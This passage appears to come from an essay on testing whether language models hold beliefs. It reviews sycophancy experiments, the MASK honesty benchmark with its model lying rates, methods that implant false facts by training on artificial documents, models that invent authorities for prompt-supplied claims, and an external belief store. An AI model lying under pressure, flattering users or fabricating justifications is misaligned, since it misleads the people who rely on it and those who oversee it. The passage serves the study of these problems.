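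Model D's results are ambiguous. It agrees with the user more often than with a stranger, which suggests capitulation, but its answers also shift a lot after a stranger's claim. (With 100 conversations in each condition, chance can easily produce a gap of ten points between rates near one half, but rarely a gap of 19.) After the user's claim, it answers "Sydney" in 60 conversations but books a flight there in only 31. Perhaps about half of the instances that answered "Sydney" had changed their minds and the rest were placating the user. Or they may all have accepted the claim weakly, so that it only sometimes affected what they did next.

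Researchers could narrow this down by copying each of those 60 conversations ten times and asking every copy to book the flight. If some conversations nearly always led to Sydney and others to Canberra, D's instances had come to differ from one another. If the copies of every conversation split between the two cities, each instance was itself inconsistent, and the seven tests can't show whether it held a new belief badly or no longer had one.

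### Asking for a probability

Most chatbot users can't run hundreds of conversations, but they can open a new one, ask the question before mentioning their own opinion, ask for a probability, and repeat this a few times in different words. For the best models Smolin and Wilder tested, one such probability had over 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers, but for weak models it had much less.

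A user who relies on these probabilities should check whether they guide the model's decisions. Yamin and colleagues derived two conditions, sufficiency and monotonicity, that together completely test this within a single decision task. Both are needed. For example, an agent that reports random numbers and acts at random satisfies sufficiency, because its actions contain no information missing from its reports.

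The researchers also asked for the same probability after telling the model that they would score its answer by squared error. An agent that wants a good score under this rule should report its real credence. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question, but those of Llama 4 Scout changed considerably more. A user can run the same check without knowing the right answer.

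A further check concerns whether the probabilities fit together. Suppose a model thinks that 40% of patients like this one have high blood pressure, and gives a 30% chance of heart disease to those who do and 10% to those who don't. It should then give this patient

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18.

When Yamin and colleagues tested models in this way, the models' probabilities were usually much less consistent than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true rates. The models whose reports best matched their decisions were not necessarily more consistent. A reported probability can therefore be a useful guide to what a model will do even if it doesn't fit the model's other probabilities.

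### Neutral answers and answers under pressure

Stated probabilities are less useful when a model has some reason to misreport. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for such misreporting with 1,500 examples. Each pairs a neutral question with a prompt that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would undermine. The researchers ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no claims, add two related questions. If all the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief and count the model as lying if it contradicts that belief under pressure. If the neutral answers conflict, they count the model as having no belief.

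Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claim to offer new evidence, so a changed answer is unlikely to be a legitimate update. Their "no belief" label is less convincing. A model that answers Canberra 90% of the time, independently each time, will give three matching answers only 73% of the time, so the label would often apply to a model that was fairly confident but not certain. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often.

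Of ten prominent models from 2024 and early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

Later scores are much higher but need careful interpretation. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the top models scored about 96%. The score is the share of cases in which a model does not lie, so it includes cases where the model evades the question or has no clear belief. Scale Labs put such cases at roughly 25% to 35% of responses. If that range holds for the top models, they answered honestly only 61% to 71% of the time. The LessWrong post *smarter models lie less* criticises the scoring for this reason and recommends also reporting the share of honest answers. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) defines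 its honesty score as the proportion of honest responses, and gives about 45% for Code World Model, an open model for programming, and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. It also uses a normalised score that leaves out cases where the testers couldn't identify what the model knew.

Someone who thinks beliefs belong to conversations could object that MASK usually takes the belief from one instance and the lie from another. Ren and colleagues partly answer this objection. They continued GPT-4o's conversations with a message that was designed to remove the pressure and asked about what it had just said. Its replies matched their "honest" or "dishonest" labels in 83.6% of cases, so the instance that had made the false statement could usually retract it.

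### Why a firm answer can still be false

A model can be honest and consistent and still be wrong. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced such models by training Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all took a false claim for granted. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

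Models trained in this way used the false claims in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. They usually kept the claims through four turns of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, and often argued that the other model was mistaken. Telling them that they had just been trained on a falsehood and should answer from first principles made only a small difference. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Truth probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the true claims they replaced as false.

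A model trained to believe that Sydney is Australia's capital could therefore do very well on the seven tests. It would answer Sydney in new conversations, resist a user who said Canberra without giving a reason, and book a flight to Sydney when asked for one to the capital. Firmness helps us predict how a model will respond to the next objection. We have to check a sample of its firm answers against independent sources to find out how often they are true.

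Implanting a false belief worked less well when it contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked what was wrong with a text that stated it. Asking a model to criticise its own view is a useful extra test, but it missed most of the more plausible falsehoods, which users are least likely to notice unaided.

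Developers can also spoil a test by training models to pass it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a single model believe whatever appeared in a special field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false claims, with each document's claim in that field, then tested it on claims it had never seen. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated the new claim as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

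These beliefs held up less well under challenge than beliefs that researchers had trained in individually. Sutradhar and Roger had a user ask whether the model was sure, then tell it that authoritative sources disagreed. Further training raised the share of claims that survived, but it rewarded the model for acting on a claim without ever naming the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. Naming the prompt was their main sign that a belief was shallow, so, as they acknowledge, this training makes their measurements harder to trust. A developer who rewarded a model for holding firm after "Are you sure?" and then cited its firmness as evidence of belief would have the same problem.

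### Facts, values and reports about the model itself

All seven tests apply to factual claims, because there is a fact for the evidence to bear on. They are harder to apply to value judgements. If a user says that it was wrong to break a promise to a friend, her opinion may be some evidence about the ethics, but it is much better evidence about what she would like to hear. No reference work will settle the question either. MASK leaves such cases out, but Atwell and colleagues include them in *BASIL*.

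Some questions that look like value judgements are factual. *BASIL* includes one task on whether an action is moral and another on whether people in a particular country would find it acceptable. A survey could answer the second question, so a model should defer more readily to a user who has lived in that country than to one who hasn't. The best way to test a model's view on whether the action is moral is to give it a reason to change its answer and then withdraw that reason. For example, a model might judge that a speaker was wrong to break a promise to a friend, change its answer when told that the friend had released the speaker from the promise, and change back when told that this never happened. That would look like judgement, whereas agreeing with the user throughout would look like flattery. A model's refusal to take sides isn't evidence that it lacks a belief, since developers may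 have trained it not to share its opinions.

A model's reports about itself are the least trustworthy kind of reply, unless we can check them against its behaviour. We can check "I'm 70% confident" against how often the model is right, and for strong models the two match quite well. "I changed my mind because your argument persuaded me" is much harder to check. Sutradhar and Roger's models invented authorities to support claims that had come from the prompt and dismissed the truth as outdated, so asking them why they believed a claim would have produced a fluent but false answer.

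GPT-4o's admissions in the MASK experiment don't show that it could observe its earlier state. Its statement was still in the transcript, so if it knew the relevant fact, it could reread the statement and notice that it was false, as any other reader could. To test whether a model knows something about itself that a reader wouldn't, researchers could ask it to predict what it will do in a new conversation and compare its predictions with those of another model that has seen the same transcript.

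### Storing beliefs outside the model

Some developers avoid part of this problem by keeping a list of beliefs outside the model. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built such a list around Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Each entry contains a claim, a confidence, and the claim's source, which can be the model's weights, a retrieved document, an inference or a user. When a user corrects an entry, the program accepts the correction if the entry's confidence is below 0.75 or if a retrieved document supports the user. Otherwise it keeps the entry and logs the refusal.

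Suppose the store lists Canberra as Australia's capital with a confidence of 0.9. If a user says it's Sydney, the program keeps Canberra. If a document in its collection also lists Sydney, the program switches to Sydney and outputs a statement that it was wrong. It outputs this statement only when the log contains a matching change, so the statement, unlike an ordinary chatbot's apology, is evidence of a revision.

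This is close to credibility-limited revision, with the set of credible inputs written into the program. But Cochinescu cites AGM only as a precursor and doesn't implement its postulates. Implementing them exactly would be difficult at scale because, as Almeida and Casals point out, AGM revision is computationally intractable in the worst case.

In tests built around 60 facts, the program accepted 44% of true corrections to stored beliefs and 15% of false ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent but still refused most of the true ones. How reliable the confidence figures are depends heavily on how they are produced. Figures based on the probabilities of the model's words ranked right answers above wrong ones only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. Figures based on how often repeated samples agreed did so 66% of the time.

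The rules can also produce errors. Suppose the store holds Canberra at 0.6 and a user says it's Sydney. The program accepts this even if its documents contradict her, and Cochinescu acknowledges that a hostile user could rewrite any weakly held belief in this way. The program then stores Sydney with a fixed confidence of 0.85, which is above the threshold. If she writes back to say that it was Canberra after all, the program will refuse the correction unless a document supports it, although DP2 would require it to accept. A better design would record that Sydney rested only on her word, and remove it when she retracted the claim.

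Whose beliefs these are is not obvious. In Cochinescu's design, the language model is one of several sources, so its role is closer to supplying evidence than to holding beliefs. The program decides what to accept and fills in fixed sentence templates from the store. If anything here believes that Canberra is the capital, it is the whole system. That belief could outlast both the conversation and the model, since a developer could replace Qwen with another model and leave the entry in place.

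In other designs, the software might paste the stored entries into the prompt without restricting the model's output. The entry for Canberra would then count as the system's belief only if the system used it. A developer could test this by changing the entry to Sydney and checking whether the answers, the statements about parliament and the flight bookings all changed too. Even if they did, a probe might still find Canberra represented as the capital in the model's activations. The system and the model inside it would then hold different beliefs, just as a company can have an official position that its spokesperson doesn't share.
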